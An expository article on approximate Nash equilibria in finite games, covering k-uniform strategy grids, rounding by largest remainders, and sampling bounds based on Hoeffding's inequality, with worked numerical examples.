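# Approximate Nash equilibria in small finite sets of strategies: support bounds, grids and exhaustive search

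## Games, approximate equilibria and finite candidate sets

A game is a mathematical model in which several players each choose an action and receive a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a way for all the players to act such that none of them could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and does not give a practical method for finding an equilibrium. The probabilities in an equilibrium may be irrational, and a player may have to give every available action a positive probability.

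Later theorems avoid both difficulties by allowing a small error. If each player may miss a gain of up to ε, some approximate equilibrium always belongs to a finite set of simple strategies. This set depends only on the number of players, the number of actions and ε, so we can list its members and try them one at a time until we find an approximate equilibrium.

### Games and mixed strategies

A normal-form game has n players, each with m actions. The theorems also cover players with different numbers of actions, but using a single m keeps the formulas short. An action profile consists of one action for each player, so there are m^n profiles. Player i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number to each profile. The input size is the total number of payoffs, N = n·m^n. This is 20,402 for a two-player game with 101 actions per player, and almost 21 million for a twenty-player game with only two actions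 per player.

A mixed strategy xᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's actions, with xᵢ(a) the probability of action a. Its support is the set of actions that have positive probability. A pure strategy puts probability 1 on a single action. When the players draw their actions independently, player i's expected payoff from the profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is

uᵢ(x) = Σ x₁(a₁) · x₂(a₂) · … · xₙ(aₙ) · uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ),

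where the sum runs over all m^n action profiles. The symbol x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everybody except player i, so uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) is what player i expects from action a while the others keep to x.

The profile x is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every mixed strategy y. Read literally, this is an infinite list of conditions, because there are infinitely many mixed strategies y. Nash reduced it to a finite one by noticing that the payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities:

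uᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) = Σ y(a) · uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ), summed over player i's m actions.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of m numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If no single action improves on x, no mixture does either, so n·m comparisons are enough to check x. At an equilibrium, every action in a player's support must be a best reply, because putting weight on a worse action would lower the player's average payoff below that of the best reply.

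### Tolerating a small error

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another action: uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − ε for every player i and every action a. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013) use this definition in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*. It covers only pure deviations, but the same bound holds for mixed ones because their payoffs are weighted averages of the pure payoffs.

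A well-supported ε-equilibrium requires every action in a player's support to have an expected payoff within ε of that player's best reply. Any such profile is also an ε-equilibrium, since a player's payoff is an average over the support, but the converse is false. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, give a two-by-two example. The row player plays a row that gives them a payoff of 1 whatever the column player does. Against that row, the column player gets 1 from the second column and 0 from the first. If the column player picks the first column with probability ε, their expected loss is only ε, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium. But the first column is then in the support, and its payoff is 1 below the best reply, the largest shortfall possible when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

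One can repair such profiles, but the approximation becomes less precise. For two players, Li and colleagues cite a polynomial-time procedure of Chen, Deng and Teng that turns any ε²/8-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium. Reaching a well-supported error of 0.1 this way requires starting from an ordinary error of 0.00125. More precision is lost with more players. For n players, *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) gives an increase in error from ε to the order of n·√ε.

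When a game has many players, it also makes sense to relax the equilibrium condition for some of them. Arieli and Babichenko (2018), in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players*, study weak ε-equilibria, in which all but a fraction δ of the players are within ε of a best reply.

All of these definitions concern players' incentives, and a profile that satisfies them can still be far from every exact equilibrium. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, describes three-player games with an ε-equilibrium at distance almost 1 from every exact equilibrium, even though ε is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. An ε-equilibrium is therefore not a reliable guide to how the players would behave at an exact equilibrium.

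### The scale of payoffs

An additive error is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, so the theorems assume that all payoffs lie in [0,1]. This assumption loses no generality for exact equilibria, because subtracting a player's smallest payoff from all that player's payoffs, then dividing by the difference between the largest and the smallest, doesn't change how the player's options rank. *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021) relies on this equivalence, as does most of the literature.

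The error, however, changes with the scale. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, point out that in the original units ε is multiplied by the maximum payoff minus the minimum. If a player's payoffs run from a loss of $200 to a gain of $300, then ε = 0.01 means that the player may be forgoing up to $5. If we add one outcome worth minus $1,000,000, however unlikely anyone is to reach it, the player may be forgoing about $10,000 at the same ε. The guarantee is therefore weak for games with a few extreme outcomes. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2011), in *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium*, take payoffs from [−1,1] instead, so an error of ε on their scale is ε/2 on this one.

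### Why no list of exact equilibria will do

Without the error term, no finite list fixed in advance could work, even for two players with two actions each. Let p be a number strictly between 0 and 1. The row player earns 1 when the two players choose differently numbered actions and 0 otherwise. The column player earns 1 − p when both choose their first action, p when both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. The row player wants the choices to differ and the column player wants them to match, so neither plays a pure strategy in equilibrium. The column player is willing to mix only if the row player chooses the first action with probability exactly p. Each of the infinitely many values of p therefore gives a game with a different unique equilibrium.

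Exhaustive search can find an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs. Yannakakis explains that once the two supports are fixed, the requirement that all actions in a support earn the same payoff is a system of linear equations, and that some equilibrium has rational probabilities. Trying every pair of supports finds such an equilibrium, but a player with m actions has 2^m − 1 possible supports.

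With three players the equations stop being linear, because each player's payoff multiplies the probabilities of two opponents. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give a small game in which this matters. Each player has two actions, and every payoff is 0 except in these cases:

| Player | First action pays | Second action pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if player 2 plays first and player 3 plays second | 1 if player 2 plays second |
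| 2 | 1 if players 1 and 3 both play second | 1 if player 3 plays first |
| 3 | 2 if players 1 and 2 both play first | 1 unless players 1 and 2 both play first |

("First" and "second" in the cells refer to a player's first and second action.)

Orzech and Rinard check case by case that no equilibrium has any player using a pure strategy. Each player must therefore be indifferent between the two actions. Let p, q and r be the probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 choose their first action. Indifference requires

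- q(1 − r) = 1 − q for player 1,
- (1 − p)(1 − r) = r for player 2,
- 2pq = 1 − pq for player 3.

The first equation gives q = 1/(2 − r), and the second gives p = (1 − 2r)/(1 − r). Substituting both into the third gives r² + 3r − 1 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is r = (√13 − 3)/2, about 0.303. The other two probabilities, p ≈ 0.566 and q ≈ 0.589, also involve √13. This is the game's only equilibrium, and all three players use irrational probabilities in it. Nash's original paper contains another example, a simplified three-man poker game whose only equilibrium involves √321. For every n ≥ 4, Orzech and Rinard construct games with payoffs 0, 1 and 2 whose only equilibrium has probabilities that cannot be written using fractions and roots of any order. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) treats irrationality as a main reason to look for ε-equilibria,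 which a computer can write down.

The other obstacle is the size of the support, and here two players are enough. Let m be odd, arrange the m actions in a circle, and let each action beat the (m − 1)/2 actions that follow it and lose to the rest. With m = 3 this is rock-paper-scissors. A win pays 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. Against an opponent who plays every action with probability 1/m, any action at all earns

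(1/m) · (1/2 + (m − 1)/2) = 1/2,

so it is an equilibrium for both players to randomise uniformly.

*Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) proves by a short parity argument that there is no other equilibrium. Any equilibrium strategy must earn exactly 1/2 against each opposing action. Doubling the payoffs turns this condition into a system of linear equations whose matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 or 2 elsewhere. The determinant of such a matrix is odd, so it is not zero and the system has a single solution. With 101 actions, a player in equilibrium must therefore randomise over all 101. Lipton and colleagues object to such equilibria on practical as well as computational grounds. If actions are resources that a player must keep ready, they argue, an equilibrium that uses all of them is close to useless.

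### Strategies on a grid

The theorems replace arbitrary mixed strategies with k-uniform ones, whose probabilities are all whole multiples of 1/k. Equivalently, a player writes a list of k actions, with repeats allowed, and picks an entry uniformly at random. This second description is more useful in proofs. The number k determines how fine the probabilities are and also limits the support to k actions.

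Counting them is a standard exercise. Draw k dots in a row and insert m − 1 bars to divide them into m groups; the size of each group is the number of times the corresponding action appears on the list. Choosing which of the m + k − 1 positions hold dots fixes the strategy, so there are C(m+k−1, k) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For m = 3 and k = 4 the count is C(6, 4) = 15. In quarters, and in the order rock, paper, scissors, they are:

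| Probabilities | Strategies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,0,0), (0,4,0), (0,0,4) | 3 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | (3,1,0), (3,0,1), (1,3,0), (0,3,1), (1,0,3), (0,1,3) | 6 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | (2,2,0), (2,0,2), (0,2,2) | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | (2,1,1), (1,2,1), (1,1,2) | 3 |

The exact equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is not among them. Suppose both players use (2,1,1), playing rock half the time. Each player's expected payoff is 1/2. The best reply is paper, which earns 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, so the profile is a 1/8-equilibrium. Scissors is also in the support but earns only 3/8, which is 1/4 less than paper, so the profile is well supported only with an error of 1/4.

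None of the 15 × 15 = 225 profiles on this grid has an error below 1/8. Each of the 15 strategies leaves the opponent a reply worth at least 5/8, and the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. Their possible gains therefore add up to at least 1/4, so at least one player can gain 1/8 or more. A search of this grid would not find a 0.1-equilibrium. The coarser grid with k = 3 contains the exact equilibrium, so a larger k is not always better for a given game.

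### Candidate sets and the search

A search is reliable when a theorem guarantees that it will find an ε-equilibrium. The theorems in this area give an explicit number K, depending only on n, m and ε, such that for every k above K, every game with n players and m actions has a k-uniform ε-equilibrium. In the version of Babichenko and colleagues, K is (8/ε²) · ln(8mn/ε), where ln is the natural logarithm. The proofs start from an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem and need not be known to use the result. They then either round its probabilities or draw k random actions from each player's strategy.

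For such a k, there are C(m+k−1, k)^n k-uniform profiles. They form a candidate set, which is a finite set of profiles, chosen without knowledge of the payoffs, that contains an ε-equilibrium of every game of the given size. To find one in a particular game, an algorithm goes through the set, computes uᵢ(x) and the m values uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) for each player, and stops at the first profile that passes all n·m comparisons. If the payoffs are rational, so is every number in the calculation, and the test is exact. The theorem does not identify the successful profile, but it guarantees that the search will find one. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou call algorithms of this type "oblivious", meaning that they use the game only to test strategies chosen without regard to it.

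How useful this is depends on the length of the list. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size N, such as N², and in quasi-polynomial time if the exponent may grow like log N. For N = 1,000, N² is a million, N^(log₂ N) is about 10^30, and the exponential 2^N is about 10^301. For a constant ε, the exhaustive search takes at most quasi-polynomial time.

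## Rounding probabilities to an even grid

The simplest way to prove that a grid contains an approximate equilibrium is to start from an exact one, round every probability to a nearby multiple of 1/k, and bound how much this changes each strategy and then the payoffs. The resulting theorem is that for every whole number k ≥ (n − 1)m/(2ε), every game with n players, m actions each and payoffs in [0,1] has a k-uniform ε-equilibrium.

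### Largest remainders

The method of largest remainders, which some countries use to allocate parliamentary seats, rounds probabilities to multiples of 1/k and keeps their sum at 1. It multiplies every probability by k and rounds down, which leaves some number L of the k units over. It then gives one unit each to the L actions that lost the largest fractions, and divides by k. If each probability were rounded separately, the results might not add up to 1. For example, rounding to the nearest half turns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) into (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

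*Optimal Quantization for Distribution Synthesis* (Böcherer and Geiger, 2013), a paper on generating random signals with limited precision, rounds (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) with k = 256. Multiplying by 256 gives 248.32, 2.56, 2.56 and 2.56. Rounding down gives 248, 2, 2 and 2, which leaves two units over. Adding these to two of the three small entries gives (248, 3, 3, 2)/256.

This method never adds an action to the support. The fractions lost in rounding down add up to L, and each is less than 1, so if L is not zero, more than L actions have lost something. An action with probability 0 loses nothing, so it is never among the L that receive a unit.

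### How far a strategy moves

The total variation distance between two mixed strategies x and y is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

d(x, y) = ½ · Σ |x(a) − y(a)|.

It equals the amount of probability one must move between actions to turn x into y. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that x and y give to the same set of actions.

Let r(a) be the fraction that action a loses when we round k·x(a) down. The L actions that receive a unit each end up (1 − r(a))/k above their original probability, and all the others end up at or below theirs. The distance is therefore the total increase,

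(1/k) · (L − the sum of the L largest fractions).

All m fractions add up to L, so their average is L/m. The L largest have at least that average, and so add up to at least L²/m. The distance is then at most

(1/k) · (L − L²/m) = L(m − L)/(mk) ≤ m/(4k),

since L(m − L) is greatest when L = m/2. In the example with k = 256 the bound is 0.0039 and the true distance is 0.0034.

No other rounding rule has a better guarantee. Böcherer and Geiger prove that largest remainders finds the closest k-uniform distribution in this distance. Reznik (2010), in *Quantization of Discrete Probability Distributions*, calculates the greatest distance from any distribution to the grid, which is m/(4k) for even m and slightly less for odd m. The uniform distribution reaches the bound when m is even and k = 3m/2, because every action then has one and a half units, and half of the actions must round up and half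 down.

### From strategies to payoffs

Let x be an exact equilibrium and x′ the profile we get by rounding every player's strategy. Fix a player i and an action a, and replace the opponents' strategies by their rounded versions one at a time. When only opponent j's strategy changes, player i's expected payoff from a is an average, weighted by j's probabilities, of numbers between 0 and 1. Moving an amount d of probability can change such an average by at most d. There are n − 1 opponents, so

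|uᵢ(a, x′₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)| ≤ (n − 1)m/(4k).

Write η for the right-hand side. Let a be an action in the support of x′ᵢ, and b any other action. Since rounding adds nothing to the support, a was already in the support of xᵢ, and so it was a best reply to x₋ᵢ. Therefore

uᵢ(a, x′₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − η ≥ uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) − η ≥ uᵢ(b, x′₋ᵢ) − 2η.

Every action that player i uses is within 2η = (n − 1)m/(2k) of the best reply. If k ≥ (n − 1)m/(2ε), this bound is at most ε, which proves the theorem. In fact, x′ is a well-supported ε-equilibrium, which is slightly stronger than the theorem states.

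For two players with 100 actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound is k = 1 · 100/0.2 = 500. For 100 players with two actions each and the same ε, it is k = 99 · 2/0.2 = 990.

A smaller case shows the theorem at work. In the three-player game of Orzech and Rinard, the equilibrium probabilities of the first actions are about 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303. After halving player 3's payoffs to bring them into [0,1], the theorem gives k = 2 · 2/0.2 = 20 for ε = 0.1. Rounding to twentieths gives 0.55, 0.6 and 0.3. The two actions of each player now earn:

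| Player | First action | Second action | Possible gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.45 · 0.7 = 0.315 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.55 · 0.6 = 0.33 | (1 − 0.33)/2 = 0.335 | 0.0015 |

The profile is a 0.009-equilibrium, so its error is about one eleventh of the theorem's bound. If the equilibrium weren't known, a search would have 21 strategies per player to try, or 9,261 profiles in all.

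### Earlier versions of the bound

In *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, first presented in 2001, Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013) use the same idea for two-action games in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. They bound the rounding error separately for each combination of the neighbours' actions and add up the bounds, so their k grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. For ten players who are all neighbours and ε = 0.1, this requires k of about 680,000 on the payoff scale used here, while bounding the error by changing one opponent's strategy at a time gives k = 90.

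*On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) gives a proof, taken from an unpublished 2002 note, that makes the growth linear. For an ordinary game the bound is 2(n − 1)m/ε, four times the one above. One factor of two comes from letting all m probabilities move by the full 1/k, which rounding by largest remainders rules out. The other comes from a looser estimate of how the errors of several opponents combine.

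Ortiz stresses that the theorem applies to every exact equilibrium of a game, since the proof can start from any of them. Rounding by largest remainders changes each probability by less than 1/k, so a complete search of the grid finds an ε-equilibrium close to each exact one. This helps someone who wants a particular kind of equilibrium, such as one with a high total payoff. The search may also return ε-equilibria that are far from any exact one.

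### More accuracy than an equilibrium needs

Rounding keeps the whole strategy nearly intact. If two strategies are within total variation distance δ, their average payoffs differ by at most δ for every assignment of payoffs in [0,1] to the m actions. A particular game involves far fewer averages. In a two-player game, the row player's strategy affects the column player only through m numbers, the expected payoffs of the column player's m actions. With n players there are n·m such numbers in total. A strategy that preserves these numbers is good enough, even if it differs greatly from the original.

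Lipton and colleagues explain in a remark why they did not prove their theorem by approximating the equilibrium strategies directly. Strategies close to the equilibrium in the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance, form an ε-equilibrium, but they may need a large support. A small support is enough to get close in the largest single difference, but that doesn't guarantee an ε-equilibrium.

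The circular game of the previous section illustrates both failures. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses uniformly among 101 actions, each of which beats the next 50. A strategy that uses only s of these actions omits actions with total equilibrium probability 1 − s/101, so its total variation distance from the equilibrium is at least 1 − s/101. For ε = 0.1 and two players, the proof above requires this distance to be at most 0.05, so the strategy must use at least 96 actions.

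Yet five actions are enough for a 0.1-equilibrium. Suppose the actions are numbered from 0 to 100 and both players randomise evenly over 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each player's expected payoff is 1/2 by symmetry. No action beats more than three of the five, because any four of them span more than 50 places on the circle. The best reply therefore earns 3/5, a gain of 0.1.

Now let both players randomise evenly over the 50 actions from 1 to 50. Each probability is within about 0.01 of its equilibrium value, but action 0 beats all 50 actions, so a player who switches to it earns 1 instead of 1/2.

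| Both players randomise evenly over | Total variation distance from equilibrium | Largest difference in one probability | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions 1 to 50 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| Actions 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0.950 | 0.190 | 0.1 |

Both distance measures rank the last two strategies in the wrong order because neither reflects how evenly the chosen actions are spread around the circle, which is what matters in this game.

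Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) meet the same difficulty in a more general setting in *A Unifying Framework for Quasi-Polynomial Optimization of Fixed-degree Polynomials*. Among the usual distances, only the sum of absolute differences limits the change in payoff by a constant independent of m, but it is also the only one for which no short list of strategies comes close to all the others. They therefore approximate the values of the relevant functions without requiring the strategies themselves to be close, as proofs by random sampling also do.

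### Whether better rounding would help

The same example shows that k must grow in proportion to m for the rounding itself to work, not only for the proof. With k = 50, rounding down removes the same fraction from each of the 101 actions. If we number the actions from 1 to 101 and break ties in favor of the lower number, the largest remainders method produces the bad strategy in the middle row of the table.

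Nearest-point rounding also needs k to grow in proportion to n. Suppose b pairs of players each play the two-action game from the previous section, with the equilibrium probability of the row player choosing the first action set to 1/b. Another player, the observer, can either take a certain 0.5 or bet that at least one row player will choose the first action. The bet wins with probability 1 − (1 − 1/b)^b, which is more than 0.63, so the observer bets. But if k is less than b/2, every 1/b rounds down to 0. The bet then never wins, and the observer gives up 0.5 by making it. There are n = 2b + 1 players, so rounding fails for every k below (n − 1)/4.

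Rounding some of the row players' probabilities up and the others down would do better here. But for k below √(log n)/8, Arieli and Babichenko construct a two-action game in which no way of rounding the players' probabilities up or down to an adjacent multiple of 1/k yields a 0.1-equilibrium. Choosing the rounding directions carefully may still help when k is between that limit and the linear bound.

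### When to round

Ortiz compares rounding with random sampling, for which the required k grows only logarithmically with m but in proportion to 1/ε². Rounding is better when the players have few actions and the error must be small. For three players with two actions each and ε = 0.01, rounding needs k = 200, or about 8 million profiles. For the same game, the sampling bound of Babichenko and colleagues gives a k of about 678,000, or about 3 · 10^17 profiles. Rounding also needs a smaller k in both cases worked out above (500 versus roughly 5,500, and 990 versus roughly 7,700). For two players and ε = 0.1, sampling needs a smaller k only from about 1,800 actions.

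A smaller k does not make the search practical. With 100 actions and k = 500, each player has about 10^115 strategies on the grid but only about 10^30 possible supports, so for two players with rational payoffs the exact search over pairs of supports is far shorter. If ε is at most 1/2, the grid for two players is never smaller than the list of supports, because k is then at least m and every set of actions is the support of at least one k-uniform strategy. Rounding becomes worthwhile as a search method with three or more players, where fixing the supports no longer leaves linear equations, but only if each player has just a few actions.

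## Sampling from an equilibrium in two-player games

Rounding fills a k-uniform strategy's list of k actions by giving each action a share of the places close to its equilibrium probability. The sampling method instead fills each place with an independent random draw from the equilibrium strategy. When k is much smaller than m, most actions are missing from the list, so it is a poor copy of the strategy. But any one average computed from the list is probably close to the true one, as with a poll of a thousand voters in a large country. An equilibrium between two players depends on only 2m averages, and a list whose length grows like ln m can closely approximate all of them at once.

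### Zero-sum games

Sampling was first used in this subject for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. We call the players Min and Max and assume that Min pays Max an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on both their actions. Every such game has a value V, by von Neumann's min-max theorem. Min has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected payment at or below V whatever Max does, and Max has one that keeps it at or above V whatever Min does. Such strategies are called optimal, and any optimal strategy for Min forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for Max.

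Althöfer's *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994) and Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994) independently showed that short lists are almost as good. In Lipton and Young's version, if Max has m actions and k ≥ ln(m)/(2ε²), then Min has a k-uniform strategy that keeps the expected payment at or below V + ε. This bound on k doesn't depend on how many actions Min has.

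The proof needs one fact from probability. Take k independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value μ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their average is t or more above μ by

e^(−2kt²).

The same bound holds for falling t or more below μ, so the probability that the average differs from μ by t or more is at most 2e^(−2kt²). For example, in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the share of heads differs from a half by at least 0.2 is at most 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. The inequality holds for any distribution of the numbers, so it applies to any game with payoffs in [0,1].

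Suppose we draw k actions independently from Min's optimal strategy. For any fixed action of Max's, the payments to Max against these draws are independent numbers in [0,1] with an expected value of at most V. Their average reaches V + ε with probability at most e^(−2kε²), which is below 1/m if k > ln(m)/(2ε²). The expected number of Max's m actions that average V + ε or more against the draws is therefore below 1. Since this number is always whole, it must be zero for at least one list of k draws.

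Lipton and Young had in mind games too large to write down. If the opponent has 2^100 actions and ε = 0.1, a list of 3,466 actions is enough. In their main application, one player chooses a circuit (a fixed-size program that answers yes or no) and the other chooses an input, trying to make the circuit answer wrongly. There are about 2^s circuits of size s, so the length of a good list of inputs need only be proportional to s. Suppose that any circuit that answers correctly on every ℓ-bit input must be at least 27ℓ times larger than s. Then, for large enough ℓ, there is a list of 9s inputs such that every circuit of size s answers at least a sixth of them wrongly. A short list can therefore certify that no small circuit solves the problem.

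Let A be a matrix with r rows and entries in [0,1], and let p be any probability distribution over its columns. Althöfer showed that there is a distribution q on the order of ln(r)/ε² columns such that every entry of Aq is within ε of the corresponding entry of Ap. In a game, p is a mixed strategy and the rows are the opponent's actions, so replacing p with the sparse strategy q changes the payoff of each action by at most ε. This holds even if p is not optimal and the game is not zero-sum.

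### The theorem for all two-player games

In a zero-sum game, a pair of near-optimal strategies is also a near-equilibrium. If Min's strategy keeps the payoff at or below V + ε/2 against every strategy of Max, and Max's strategy keeps it at or above V − ε/2 against every strategy of Min, then neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Lists of length 2 ln(m)/ε² achieve these bounds.

Other games have no single value to aim at, because their equilibria can give a player different payoffs. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) give the example of two friends choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Each gets 2 from eating together at their favourite, 1 from eating together at the other and 0 from eating alone. The game has three equilibria. In two of them the friends meet at one of the restaurants, and one gets 2 and the other 1. In the third,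 both randomise and each expects only 2/3. Limiting the opponent's payoff also need not help a player, because the two payoffs no longer add up to a constant.

Lipton and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2003. Let m be the number of actions of the player who has more. For every equilibrium (x, y) of a two-player game, every ε > 0 and every k ≥ 12 ln(m)/ε², some pair of k-uniform strategies is an ε-equilibrium and gives each player a payoff within ε of their payoff at (x, y). They mention that Althöfer had claimed, without details, a similar result for games that are not zero-sum.

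Later authors shortened the proof and improved the constant. The version below follows the lecture notes and Babichenko and Peretz's *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* (2018), and works for every k > 2 ln(4m)/ε².

Let player 1 use x and player 2 use y in the exact equilibrium. Draw k actions independently from x and call the uniform distribution on this list x′. Draw k more from y to get y′. For each action a of player 1, the payoff u₁(a, y′) is the average of k independent numbers in [0,1], one for each draw from y, and their expected value is u₁(a, y). Hoeffding's inequality with t = ε/2 therefore gives

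P( |u₁(a, y′) − u₁(a, y)| ≥ ε/2 ) ≤ 2e^(−kε²/2).

The same holds for each action b of player 2, comparing u₂(x′, b) with u₂(x, b). There are 2m such payoffs in all. The probability that at least one of them is off by ε/2 or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities,

2m · 2e^(−kε²/2) = 4m · e^(−kε²/2),

which is less than 1 exactly when k > 2 ln(4m)/ε². So with positive probability all 2m payoffs are accurate to within ε/2, and at least one pair of lists with this property must exist.

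It remains to show that such a pair is an approximate equilibrium. Every action on player 1's list came from the support of x, and at an exact equilibrium the support contains only best replies to y. Let a be an action on the list and c any other action of player 1. Then

u₁(a, y′) > u₁(a, y) − ε/2 ≥ u₁(c, y) − ε/2 > u₁(c, y′) − ε.

The middle step holds because a is a best reply to y, and the outer steps hold because the sample is accurate, so no action beats a by as much as ε. The same argument works for player 2, so (x′, y′) is a well-supported ε-equilibrium, not only an ordinary one.

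Sampling also approximately preserves the payoffs of the original equilibrium. Each action on player 1's list earned exactly u₁(x, y) against y, so it earns within ε/2 of that against y′, and so does the average over the list. Someone who wants an equilibrium with particular payoffs can therefore search the k-uniform profiles for those payoffs, allowing for an error of ε/2.

Choosing the two lists separately lowers the bound slightly further. The accuracy of player 1's payoffs depends only on the list drawn from y, and the accuracy of player 2's payoffs only on the list drawn from x. Each list therefore has to keep only m payoffs accurate, and k > 2 ln(2m)/ε² is enough. This is Althöfer's lemma applied once to each player's payoffs, so extending the result beyond zero-sum games needed little more than the observation about best replies.

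### Where the constant 12 comes from

The 2003 proof shows directly that player 1's payoff u₁(x′, y′) is close to u₁(x, y), without using the fact that sampled actions are best replies. It replaces x with x′ and then y with y′, with an error of at most ε/4 for each replacement. In Hoeffding's inequality, halving the tolerance quadruples the sample size, so k must be about four times as large as it would be for an error of ε/2. Rounding up to cover smaller terms brings the constant to 12.

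Half of that work is unnecessary. Every action on the list earns player 1 the same payoff against y, so replacing x with x′ while player 2 still uses y leaves that payoff unchanged. The larger constant thus comes from how Lipton and colleagues control the payoffs, and the payoff guarantee does not require it.

Their final inequality also counts some of the unlikely events once for every action. At the smallest k the theorem allows, the inequality therefore holds only if m ≥ 66. The theorem is still true for every m ≥ 2, because 12 ln m is then larger than 2 ln(4m), so the shorter proof applies.

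### Players as crowds

Babichenko (2018), in *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, reaches a bound of the same logarithmic order by a different method. He replaces each player with a crowd of k people, each of whom picks one action. Everyone in a crowd has the original player's payoffs and plays against the average behaviour of the opposing crowd. If one person switches actions, their crowd's mixture changes by only 1/k, so each person has little influence on the other crowd's payoffs.

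By Nash's theorem, this larger game has an equilibrium, though everyone may randomise in it. If each person then draws an action from their equilibrium strategy, the average behaviour of each crowd will probably leave the other crowd's payoffs nearly unchanged, because each individual has little influence. The drawn actions were best replies to the original mixture, so they remain nearly best replies. With positive probability, they therefore form an approximate equilibrium in which each person plays a single action.

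The k actions chosen by each crowd define a k-uniform strategy, so the crowds together give a k-uniform profile of the original game. Each member's action must be nearly a best response, which is the well-supported condition.

### How long the lists are

Take a game with 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.5. The shorter proof requires

k > 2 · ln(4,000)/0.25 = 66.35,

so k = 67. Each player can ignore at least 933 of the 1,000 actions. Rounding would need k = 1,000 for the same error. An average of 67 numbers in [0,1] has a standard deviation of at most 0.061, so a miss of 0.25 is more than four standard deviations. Misses of that size are rare enough for all 2,000 payoffs to avoid them together with positive probability.

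The error ε affects k much more than the number of actions does. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the list 25 times as long, while increasing the number of actions from a thousand to a million adds only 55 places to it.

| Actions per player | ε = 0.5, shorter proof | ε = 0.5, 2003 constant | ε = 0.1, shorter proof | ε = 0.1, 2003 constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 222 | 1,199 | 5,527 |
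| 1,000 | 67 | 332 | 1,659 | 8,290 |
| 10,000 | 85 | 443 | 2,120 | 11,053 |
| 1,000,000 | 122 | 664 | 3,041 | 16,579 |

Many of these entries exceed the number of actions in their row. A list of 1,659 places can include all 1,000 actions, so the theorem doesn't limit the support for that game. With the 2003 constant, the theorem gives no limit for games with fewer than about 270 actions at ε = 0.5, or fewer than about 11,200 at ε = 0.1. The shorter proof lowers these thresholds to about 40 and 1,800, but most games written out by hand have fewer actions than that.

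Below the threshold, the theorem still guarantees that probabilities in multiples of 1/k are fine enough, and this grid may be coarser than the one rounding needs. At ε = 0.1, sampling needs a smaller k than rounding once there are about 1,800 actions, and the shorter proof lowers that number to about 280.

The proof guarantees that these thresholds are sufficient, but particular games may need much less. For example, the circular game with 101 actions has a 0.1-equilibrium on five actions, while the shorter proof gives k = 1,201. Some dependence on m is unavoidable, however. Babichenko and Peretz credit Althöfer with showing that the order ln m is the best possible for two-player games.

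### Keeping only the payoffs

If the players don't need an equilibrium, the lists can be much shorter. Lipton and colleagues state that for any pair of strategies (x, y) and every k ≥ 5/ε², some pair of k-uniform strategies gives both players payoffs within ε of those at (x, y). This bound on k doesn't depend on the number of actions. They omit the proof, which is only a few lines long.

Suppose x′ and y′ are sampled as before. Player 1's payoff changes once when x′ replaces x against y, and again when y′ replaces y against x′. By Hoeffding's inequality, each change has probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2) of being ε/2 or more. With two players there are four such changes, so the probability that at least one is that large is at most 8e^(−kε²/2). This is less than 1 once k exceeds 2 ln(8)/ε², or about 4.16/ε². For ε = 0.1 the theorem's k is 500, regardless of the number of actions. The logarithm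 of m in the equilibrium theorem comes entirely from checking every possible deviation.

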